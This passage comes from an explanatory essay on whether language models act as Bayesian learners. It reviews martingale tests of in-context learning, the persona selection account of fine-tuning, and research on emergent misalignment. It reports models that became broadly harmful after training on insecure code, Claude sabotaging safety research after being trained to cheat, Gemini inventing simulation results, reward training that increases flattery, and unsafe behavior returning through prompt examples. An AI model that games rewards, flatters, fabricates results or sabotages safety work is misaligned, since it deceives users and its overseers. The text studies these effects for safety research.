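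Other results fit the theory less well, because a lower loss on held-out documents did not always come with higher accuracy on prompts. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33, but they answered 81 and 85 percent of prompts correctly. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss, 1.35, answered 96 percent correctly. Two networks can fit the documents equally well and still make different predictions on prompts, because prompts are so improbable in training that they barely affect the average loss. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that the model fits the training distribution exactly.

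Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. Even an exact Bayesian might be somewhat sensitive to order, since order is informative in a hidden Markov model, and accuracy figures cannot separate this effect from the network's errors.

### Forecasts that should not drift

Nobody knows the concepts behind real text, but a researcher can put data with a known structure into a prompt. Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same tosses is equally probable. A forecaster who treats them as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property: its forecast must not be expected to drift as it samples further tosses from its own predictions. In symbols, for every k,

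`P(toss n+1 is heads | first n tosses) = P(toss n+k is heads | first n tosses)`

After three heads and a tail, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. If the forecaster samples the fifth toss from this forecast, the toss is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, so the forecast does not drift on average.

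Another forecaster also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.80 after heads and 0.60 after tails. Its forecast after the made-up toss averages 0.73, which is higher than 2/3 even though the toss provided no new information about the coin.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) illustrate the practical risk with a drug trial. A company knows the outcomes for 50 of 100 patients and has a language model repeatedly simulate the rest to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts drift, its prediction for a patient depends on whether it simulates that patient 51st or 100th, although the trial's design makes the order meaningless.

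Passing the test proves little by itself. A forecaster that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss would pass, because its predictions never drift, even though it learns nothing from the tosses.

### Coins, bell curves and fevers

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral (each with 7 billion weights), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. They used three kinds of data:

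- tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- draws from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records in words, where half the patients have a fever, and the probability of the disease is 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without

Each coin or bell-curve prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, described as independent and identically distributed. The model then generated half or twice that many new values, and the researchers repeated this 200 times.

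Their main statistic compares the two halves of each generated sequence:

`T₁ = (2 / Jm) · Σ_j Σ_i ( z_i − z_(i+m/2) )`

Here J is the number of sequences, m is their length, z_i is the i-th generated value in sequence j, and i runs over the first half. Without drift, T₁ differs from zero only by chance. Another statistic tests whether a generated value helps predict the difference between the next value and a later one, which it should not. To measure the model's uncertainty about the coin, the researchers also estimated the coin's bias from each generated sequence and calculated the spread of these estimates. For a Bayesian, this spread should roughly halve when the number of tosses in the prompt and the length of the generated sequences both quadruple.

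To allow for chance, they generated sequences of the same length with an exact Bayesian predictor, and counted a violation when a model's drift statistic fell outside the range containing 95 percent of the Bayesian predictor's results. The choice of prior hardly affected this range. In one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favors tails moved it by only about 0.0001.

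With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated tosses, violations were more frequent. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated ten times as many tosses as they had observed, the generated tosses drifted steadily toward one side of the coin.

The models did worse on normally distributed data. With a mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5 generated values with a variance of only 0.71, which is too low for a Bayesian who knows that single draws have variance 1. Such a Bayesian's values must have a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian range.

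The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than a Bayesian's as they observed more tosses. GPT-3.5 was also too certain when it had little data. A strong prior near the true bias could explain this early confidence, but it would be inconsistent with the model's excessive uncertainty later. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

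Failures on short sequences are stronger evidence than drift over long ones, because small errors accumulate. A model that errs with probability 1 percent at each step has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Drift over long sequences therefore rules out exact Bayesian behavior, which nobody expected, but implies little about the quality of the model's next forecast. The models tested date from 2020 to 2023, so current models may well do better or worse.

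### What a failed test refutes

A more basic problem is that a Bayesian can violate this martingale property. The gambler who expects tosses to alternate gives heads a probability of 0.3 after a head and 0.7 after a tail. After one head, the gambler's forecast of heads is 0.3 for the next toss but 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 for the toss after that. The two forecasts differ even though the gambler follows Bayes' rule exactly, because the gambler's prior does not treat the tosses as exchangeable.

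A language model's training distribution is not exchangeable either. Word order carries meaning, and even coin tosses presented as independent may not be. Suppose that 90 percent of lists of tosses report real coins with uniformly drawn biases, and that in the other 10 percent the writer invents the tosses and, following the gambler's fallacy, repeats the previous result only 30 percent of the time. Both kinds of list start with heads half the time, so seeing one head doesn't change the probability that the list is real. The Bayes forecast of heads is then 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 for the next toss and 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.658 for the toss after that. Because these forecasts differ, a network that matched this training distribution perfectly would fail the test.

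The same goes for the ideal predictor in Xie and colleagues' theorem, because hidden Markov models are not exchangeable. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Xie and colleagues' assumptions make this predictor behave much like one that treats the examples as independent. More generally, a predictor that learns efficiently from independent data should at least roughly recognize that the data are independent. This reply is reasonable, especially since the prompts included an explicit statement that the data were independent. But it only gives a reason to expect the martingale property of a good model of text, since Bayes' rule doesn't require it.

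The tests show that these models do not treat independent data in a prompt as an exact Bayesian statistician would, which is enough to warn the drug company. They do not show whether the models are close to the Bayes predictor for their training text. But if defenders of the account can use the unknown distribution of text to explain any drift, then the claim that the model is Bayes-optimal for text predicts nothing about these experiments.

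The fairest test first trains the model on exchangeable data. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with uniformly drawn biases. By the derivation, the martingale property should hold after this training if it gets close to the minimum. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to satisfying the property, but it still failed some checks. The architecture may be one obstacle. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that a language model's output depends on the positions of its tokens, so it has to learn to ignore order.

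GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst. They were also the only models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Falck and colleagues suspect it made them less Bayesian. That would not contradict the derivation, which covers only prediction loss on the training text. But the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is merely suggestive.

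A related martingale property holds for every Bayesian, whether or not the data are exchangeable. For a fixed claim, such as whether a particular law will pass, a Bayesian's expected belief after seeing new evidence must equal the present belief, or the Bayesian would already have changed it. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by measuring whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which its belief will move. If claims that start at 0.7 tend to end at 0.8, and claims that start at 0.3 tend to end at 0.2, the model is becoming entrenched. Failing the test can mean that the model updates incorrectly, but a forecaster with a badly calibrated prior can also fail it on real evidence while updating correctly, because the property assumes that each kind of evidence turns up as often as the forecaster expects.

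### What dependence on order costs

Training penalizes a network for its loss and not for depending on order as such. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, therefore ask how much loss the dependence causes. They accept that the failed tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction. Let b be the Bayes forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the data appear in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. They prove that

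`average over g of D(b‖q_g) = D(b‖q̄) + J`

where J is never negative and is zero only if the order makes no difference. J is the extra loss from using one arbitrary order instead of averaging over many.

For example, suppose the Bayes forecast for heads is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 for one order of the tosses and 0.8 for the other. Its average forecast equals the Bayes forecast, so the whole gap comes from J, which is 0.036 bits. The difference of 20 percentage points is easy to notice in a test but adds little to the loss.

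Chlon and colleagues measured the gap for two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 after 256 observed symbols, first mixing a 1 percent share of uniform guessing into each forecast. For coins, the gap was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight version. For a four-symbol source, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayes forecasts than to the raw frequencies, mainly after short prompts, where raw frequencies give unseen symbols a probability of zero.

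These gaps are small compared with the 1 bit lost on a fair toss, but they are not small for this problem. After 256 tosses, the Bayes predictor loses only about 0.003 bits more than someone who knows the coin's bias. Losing another 0.020 bits makes the smaller model's forecast about as good as a Bayes predictor's after some 30 tosses. A recurrent network trained on coins, like those of Mikulik and colleagues, had a total gap of only about 0.009 bits over 20 tosses. The measurements support the claim that language models predict coins fairly well, but they provide almost no evidence about which prior a model has, because nearly any sensible prior gives the same forecast after 256 tosses.

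### Repeated answers that settle

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property in a more ordinary use of language models, answering multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 3 (7 billion) to answer the same question repeatedly, with each model's own previous answers in view. At every step they read off the probability of each option, so they didn't have to estimate the forecasts from samples.

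In Kim and colleagues' main example, Llama's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues found roughly the reverse for coins, where short continuations were mostly fine and long ones drifted. The results are compatible because the coin prompts began with at least 20 observations, while Llama started with no answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the early answers gradually give the model information about its own uncertainty. They add that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

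Two methods reduced the drift. One asks the question several times separately and puts those answers into the prompt as a starting record. The other fine-tunes the model so that its early forecasts match the ones it would make a few answers later. If this fine-tuning brings the mismatch between early and late forecasts below ε, the remaining violation is provably at most a constant times √ε. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the drift in both models, and the starting record reduced it further.

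A settled belief can still be inaccurate. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when it answered once. When it answered repeatedly without a starting record, the option it chose most often was right only 50 percent of the time. Starting with a record of five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78 percent.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, improved in some cases and worsened in others. On CommonsenseQA, the average mismatch was 0.107 for a single answer. It rose to 0.197 with five starting answers, even though the drift decreased, but was only 0.067 when the model was also fine-tuned. On another set of questions, the five starting answers reduced the mismatch from 0.246 to 0.128.

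A model's repeated answers contain no new information about the question, so this experiment tests whether the model's beliefs are stable, not whether it learns from evidence. The results show that training can largely remove one kind of inconsistency. Because the fine-tuning rewards agreement between early and late forecasts, this result is not evidence that ordinary training on text produces Bayesian forecasts.

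### Updates with a known answer

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) puts the prior and the likelihoods into the prompt, so that the correct posterior does not depend on the distribution of text. In its simulated laboratory, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify one of eight fictional proteins. The prompt gives each protein's prior probability and distribution of properties, along with the results of up to six experiments. Each world has newly invented names and numbers, so the model cannot have memorized the answers.

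In a smaller example with four equally probable proteins, one experiment measures a property as −1.47. For Xylocorein, this property is normally distributed with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, which gives the measurement a density of 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.94 and variance 0.81, the density is 0.012, and for the other two proteins it is negligible. The odds in favor of Xylocorein are therefore 29 to 1, and its posterior probability is 0.967. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason step by step before answering, it wrote out the densities, applied Bayes' rule and answered 0.967.

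The larger tests showed the same pattern. None of the five models updated accurately without step-by-step reasoning. After the final experiment, the probability they gave the true protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The better models often picked the right protein but misjudged its probability, while the weaker ones did little better than guessing. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they used it, however many experiments they had seen, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

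Filbry and colleagues also had models play 20 Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. The game has no correct outside prior, so they compared each model's beliefs with its own judgments about each answer. If a model rates one answer as 3 times as probable for an otter as for a beaver, and another as twice as probable, it should favor the otter by 6 to 1 after both answers. The models soon departed from this rule without reasoning, but Gemma 4 mostly followed it for up to ten answers when it used reasoning. This is a weaker test than ProteinWorld, because a model can be consistent with its own judgments even if they are wrong.

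Reasoning alone was not enough in a harder version of ProteinWorld, where the posterior had no formula. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported invented results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 0.266.

A network trained on coin flips produces the Bayes forecast directly because that forecast minimizes its training loss, whereas a reasoning model calculates it explicitly using Bayes' rule. This calculation requires knowledge of statistics but no particular prior over documents. Transformers can also update beliefs directly, despite the failures without reasoning. The small transformers of Agarwal and colleagues did so with high accuracy when the input included a hidden Markov model's symbol probabilities, because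 they had trained on exactly that task.

Language models with suitable training also behave approximately like Bayesian predictors. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, learning the user's preferences from earlier choices. The untuned model, Gemma 2, agreed with an exact Bayesian assistant hardly more often than chance (one time in three). After fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84 percent of the time, and shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference. When it disagreed, it usually favored the Bayesian assistant's second choice over the third.

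Fine-tuning on the flights that users actually preferred gave only 69 percent agreement. With log loss and unlimited data, this training should also push the model toward the posterior probability that each flight is the user's favorite. That would usually lead to the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant's. In practice, a user's true choice is a noisier target, because it depends on preferences that the earlier rounds have not revealed. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on what the model has seen, so it is easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

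## Assistants and the characters learned from text

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of answer can change how it behaves on subjects that the training never covered. AI companies depend on this, because no set of training conversations covers everything users will ask. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, explains such changes as a choice among characters. During pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, a model learns to imitate the many people and fictional characters in that text. Further training on conversations then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to other writers, from 2022 onward.

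### Bayes' rule for characters

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* describes further training as an update of a probability distribution over characters. Write c for a character, P(c) for its weight after pretraining, and P(y|x, c) for the probability that this character gives answer y to request x. Training on the pair (x, y) changes the weight to

`P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / Σ_k P(k) · P(y | x, k)`

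where the sum runs over all characters k. This is the rule for coins of unknown bias, with characters in place of coins.

Suppose the Assistant is either a careful programmer, with probability 99 percent, or a saboteur, with probability 1 percent. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 2 percent of the time and the saboteur 50 percent of the time. One training answer with a hole multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 25, which raises its probability from 1 percent to 20 percent. A second such answer raises it to 86 percent. Suppose too that the careful programmer would answer an unrelated question harmfully 0.1 percent of the time and the saboteur 40 percent of the time. The two training answers then raise the probability of a harmful answer to that question from 0.5 percent to 35 percent.

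If the user asks for code with a security hole, perhaps for a course on computer security, the two characters will supply it equally often. The answer is then not evidence for either character, so their weights don't change. The same code can therefore have very different effects depending on the request.

### What follows from minimizing loss

The derivation gives some support to the claim about pretraining. Xie and colleagues' argument about hidden concepts implies that a network must infer the kind of author from a text's opening lines to predict the rest well. Two insecure answers in a prompt should therefore change a near-optimal model's predictions in the same way as updating a posterior over authors. It is a further assumption that the model represents authors as characters with personalities, and that these matter more than topic or format.

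The claim about further training does not follow from Bayes-optimality, because fine-tuning changes the weights rather than conditioning on a prompt. To minimize the loss on insecure code, a model only has to write insecure code when it receives coding requests. Other questions lie outside the support of the fine-tuning data, so any behavior on them is compatible with minimum loss. (The goals of game-playing agents are undetermined for the same reason.) Marks and colleagues add a claim about what networks learn most easily. They argue that a pretrained model can already imitate characters, and that adjusting this ability is simpler than building a new one. This hypothesis about training is plausible but unproven.

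Marks and colleagues also discuss a literal version, in which fine-tuning is the same as conditioning, and consider it somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one case, the model assigned a probability of 88 percent to the outcome leading to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other. The pretrained version typically assigned both about the same probability. A change in the model's beliefs about the Assistant's character would not explain why it expected a biased coin, so further training had changed more than those beliefs.

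New abilities are also hard to explain as a reweighting of characters learned in pretraining. No character in the pretraining text uses Anthropic's format for calling software tools, yet Claude learns it, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight that starts at zero. Marks and colleagues reply that the model learns a new fact about the Assistant, which is reasonable but goes beyond reweighting characters it already had. Genewein and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with coins, that retraining could reach a target that no prompt could.

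More than one character, or mix of characters, may also fit the trained answers. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Both fit the training data equally well, but only the lying Alice gives a reason to expect lies on other subjects.

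### Insecure code and bad behavior elsewhere

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not produce the effect.

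The security-course result is what we would expect from the saboteur example, and it shows that the code alone does not cause the damage. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the longer post, describes a similar case. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

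The size of the effect fits the account less well. At a factor of 25 per answer, a handful of answers would be enough to identify the saboteur, and after 6,000 the model should behave like the saboteur all the time. Adding a third character, an incompetent programmer who leaves holes as often as the saboteur but is otherwise harmless, lowers the predicted rate. Both characters are equally likely to write the insecure code, so training on it doesn't change their relative weights from pretraining. If the incompetent programmer started out three times as likely as the saboteur, the saboteur ends up with a weight of one quarter, and 10 percent of answers to the unrelated question are harmful. Other starting ratios can give any rate between zero and the saboteur's own 40 percent. Nobody has measured the ratio, so the observed rates of 6 and 20 percent neither confirm the account nor count against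 it.

The effect is also too easy to reverse for Bayesian updating to explain it well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed it completely by fine-tuning the misaligned model on 200 harmless examples. In the two-character example, a secure answer favors the careful programmer by only about 2 to 1, so undoing 6,000 insecure answers would take about 29,000 secure ones. A Bayesian who allowed for characters that change over time could discount old evidence, as the predictors do for coins whose bias jumps. But the persona selection model does not specify such a prior, and a simpler explanation is that gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit whatever data it processes last.

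### Characters in the activations

Several groups have looked for representations of these characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a direction they call the "toxic persona". Shifting the original model's activations along this direction produced misaligned answers, and shifting a misaligned model's activations in the opposite direction suppressed them. Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *The Assistant Axis* describes a comparable direction for the ordinary Assistant, and a model's position along it predicts when the model will start to behave uncharacteristically.

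Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. The open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference for each of four unrelated subjects, and the directions overlapped across subjects 657 times as much as random directions would.

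Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without the harmful fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses structure the model already has. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the drop to zero may partly reflect a failure to learn anything. The model had also already received assistant training when Nadaf extracted the directions, so they need not come from pretraining.

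Nadaf's comparison of insecure code with the same code framed as educational did not reproduce the original result. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers after training on the insecure版 code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, the effect of the first training step on the probabilities of misaligned answers. The insecure version had the stronger effect for 69 percent of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that the two versions shared.

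### Changes that reweighting cannot produce

If harmful fine-tuning only changes the weights of characters, it alters how often each one appears but not what each would say. A character that the user names should therefore give the same answers after the fine-tuning as before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this by having four models answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o originally gave one of the two most extreme ratings in 19 percent of its answers. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and 48 percent after training on secure code. Averaged over the four models, a measure of how consistently the characters answered repeated questions fell by 75 percent after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code.

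The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline, so the fine-tuning had specifically damaged their ability to portray distinct characters. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse and think it may occur together with reweighting. The results for secure code show that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. Even so, the damage is evidence against the literal version of the reweighting account, in which fine-tuning leaves the characters unchanged.

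Training a model to play a character also seems to differ from emergent misalignment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a character's behavior barely changed which statements a model's activations represented as true, while emergent misalignment changed this even on subjects far from that of the harmful data. If both kinds of training simply selected a character, their effects would probably be more alike.

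Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied how misaligned models describe themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six kinds of harmful data, then showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 percent of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet with ten attempts per question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the test questions, respectively.

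A malicious character might admit its malice or lie about it, so the persona selection model is consistent with both results but could not have predicted which dataset would produce which. Weckauff and colleagues note that the model also doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. They suggest that some datasets increase the weight of harmful traits but not of the traits behind self-description. In that case, however, "character" no longer means a fixed bundle of traits, and there is much less reason to infer from insecure code that the character wishes people harm.

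### Stories about villains

If misaligned characters come from pretraining text, further training on similar text might bring them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. In one model, strengthening a single direction in its activations made 62 percent of answers misaligned without such training. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the relevant directions, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did.

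A defender of the persona selection model can point out that a story about a villain is not evidence about the Assistant. In the update rule, y is the Assistant's answer to a user, and the generated pairs had that form, unlike the stories. Statements about the Assistant can also shift its behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on many sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German.

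Vetter and colleagues' comparison changed both the format and the origin of the wording. They remark that every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment came from a language model. Wang and colleagues also tried text written by people, and it caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. If harmful answers written by people did not cause misalignment even in question-and-answer form, that would count strongly against the account, since a person's malicious answer should reveal as much about character as a language model's.

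### Suppressed behavior that returns

The distinction between a character's weight and its content matters for safety training, which is supposed to suppress bad behavior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora and colleagues derive a formula with separate terms for the two. A prompt contains n examples of some behavior, and the formula gives the probability of the same behavior in the next example:

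`p(n) = [ ρ₁ · P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ · P₂^(Kn+1) ] / [ ρ₁ · P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ · P₂^(Kn) ]`

Here ρ₁ is the prior weight of a source that favors the behavior, and ρ₂ is the prior weight of the alternative. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two sources assign to an example of the behavior. The efficiency K is the number of Bayesian updates one example counts as, which may be higher for a long, informative example than for a short one. The derivation treats all examples as identical.

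If P₁ = 0.8, P₂ = 0.2, K = 1 and the source that favors the behavior has a prior weight of 0.01, each example multiplies the odds of that source by 4. The probability of the behavior is 0.21 with no examples, 0.63 after four and 0.80 after eight. If fine-tuning makes the prior weight a hundred times smaller, the probability is only 0.21 after four examples, but it reaches 0.72 after eight and 0.80 after twelve. The hundredfold reduction delays the behavior by only three to four examples because the odds grow exponentially with the number of examples. If K were 0.5, the delay would double. Preventing the behavior from returning altogether would require changing P₁, which is what the model has learned about how to carry out the behavior.

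Arora and colleagues first checked the formula on small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, with five sources in equal proportions. The fitted prior weights were roughly equal, as they should be, and K rose with the length of the examples. When they fine-tuned the networks on one of the five sources, small amounts of training mainly changed the prior weights, and larger amounts also changed the probabilities within each source. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, another common method, changed the probabilities within all five sources.

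Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had reduced the fitted prior weight of unsafe behavior, but the behavior returned as contrary examples accumulated in the prompt. They conclude that the tuning mostly changed how likely the behavior was at the start and left the underlying knowledge intact. They observed the return itself, which is the more important finding for safety, but the division into prior and knowledge depends on the formula. Nobody can check the fitted prior for language models as they could for the five artificial sources. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for the return, that the examples outweigh the earlier evidence about the Assistant.

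### Rewards in place of examples

Companies also train assistants on rewards, scoring the model's own answers and making high-scoring ones more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that one common form of this training has the shape of Bayes' rule. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of answer y to some request, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

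`J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · D(π‖π₀)`

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, and Korbak and colleagues note that models trained in this way do lose fluency and variety. To find the best policy with the penalty, define

`π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z`

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into J gives

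`J(π) = β · log Z − β · D(π‖π*)`

The optimum is π*, by the same argument that showed the mixture is optimal for log loss. It has the form of a posterior, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, flattering answers earn a reward of 1, other answers earn 0, and β is 0.5. The odds of flattery then increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 45 percent. If β were 0.1, the probability would rise to 99.96 percent.

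The formula can also partly describe a change of character. In one example, the 10 percent come from a mixture of an honest character with a weight of 14/15, who flatters 5 percent of the time, and a flatterer with a weight of 1/15, who flatters 80 percent of the time. Applying the factor of 7.4 to each character's flattering answers raises the flatterer's weight from 7 to 25 percent, but it also raises the honest character's rate of flattery from 5 to 28 percent. So even perfect training of this kind changes the characters as well as their weights.

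The likelihood in this update is also chosen. No observation has the probability e^(r/β), and halving β has the same effect as counting every reward twice. If the reward is a poor measure of what people want, the model updates on misleading evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view does not explain why, in practice, reward grows roughly with the square root of the distance from the original model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, puts learning from prompts, fine-tuning and penalized reward training into one Bayesian scheme, but cautions that practical algorithms need not reach the optimum. The penalty may not be essential either, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a given distance from the original model.

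The formula covers only the requests that appear in training, which is its most serious omission for predicting character. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for inaccurate answers on narrow subjects, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Some of its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The optimum π* for questions about car repair does not determine how the model answers questions on other subjects, so explaining this result requires the added assumption about characters, as does explaining the insecure code result.

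### Predictions made before the results

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and the persona selection model explained it afterwards. Predicting it numerically would require knowing the weight of each character before fine-tuning and the probability that each character would give the training answers. None of these studies measured either. One could estimate the probabilities from a pretrained model by describing different programmers in the prompt and measuring how likely insecure code is for each. Even rough estimates, stated before fine-tuning, would make the account falsifiable.

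For now, the account can at most predict the direction of an effect. Nadaf tested one such prediction. If all the bad answers concern medicine, a character who is bad only at medicine explains them as well as a malicious one does. Bad answers in four fields make the narrow character a less likely explanation. The same number of bad examples should therefore cause more misalignment when spread over four fields. If misalignment is merely a by-product of learning each narrow task, spreading them should cause less. Nadaf found that it caused more. The strongest form of the account also predicted that the pretrained loss would be almost flat along the character directions, so that training could move the model along them freely. Instead, the loss curved about seven times as steeply along those directions as along random ones.

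The most precise forecasts so far do not rely on characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the activations of the original model. Prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of the network. But the distances come from the model before fine-tuning, and telling a model to play an evil character did not produce the same pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the same content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. A general switch to a malicious character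 would not explain why format and distance matter so much, although a mixture of characters who are malicious only in certain settings might.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject predicts the rate on another subject. After a standard transformation of both rates, the points for five models fell close to a single line. Lines fitted to four of the models explained a median of 67 percent of the variance in the fifth for unsafe answers, and 94 percent for excessive flattery. These are predictions about new models, but they come from measurements of other models, not from a prior over characters.

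Mukherjee and colleagues ran an experiment that is hard to reconcile with any literal Bayesian update. They fine-tuned only the first three or only the last three layers of each network on the same unsafe medical advice. The slope of the line relating unsafe medical advice to unsafe do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Once the models had learned the medical behavior well, those trained in the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers on other subjects than those trained in the first layers at the same rate of unsafe medical answers. The training data were identical, so a Bayesian with a fixed prior over characters would have drawn the same conclusion about the Assistant in both cases.

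## Game-playing agents whose training leaves the goal open

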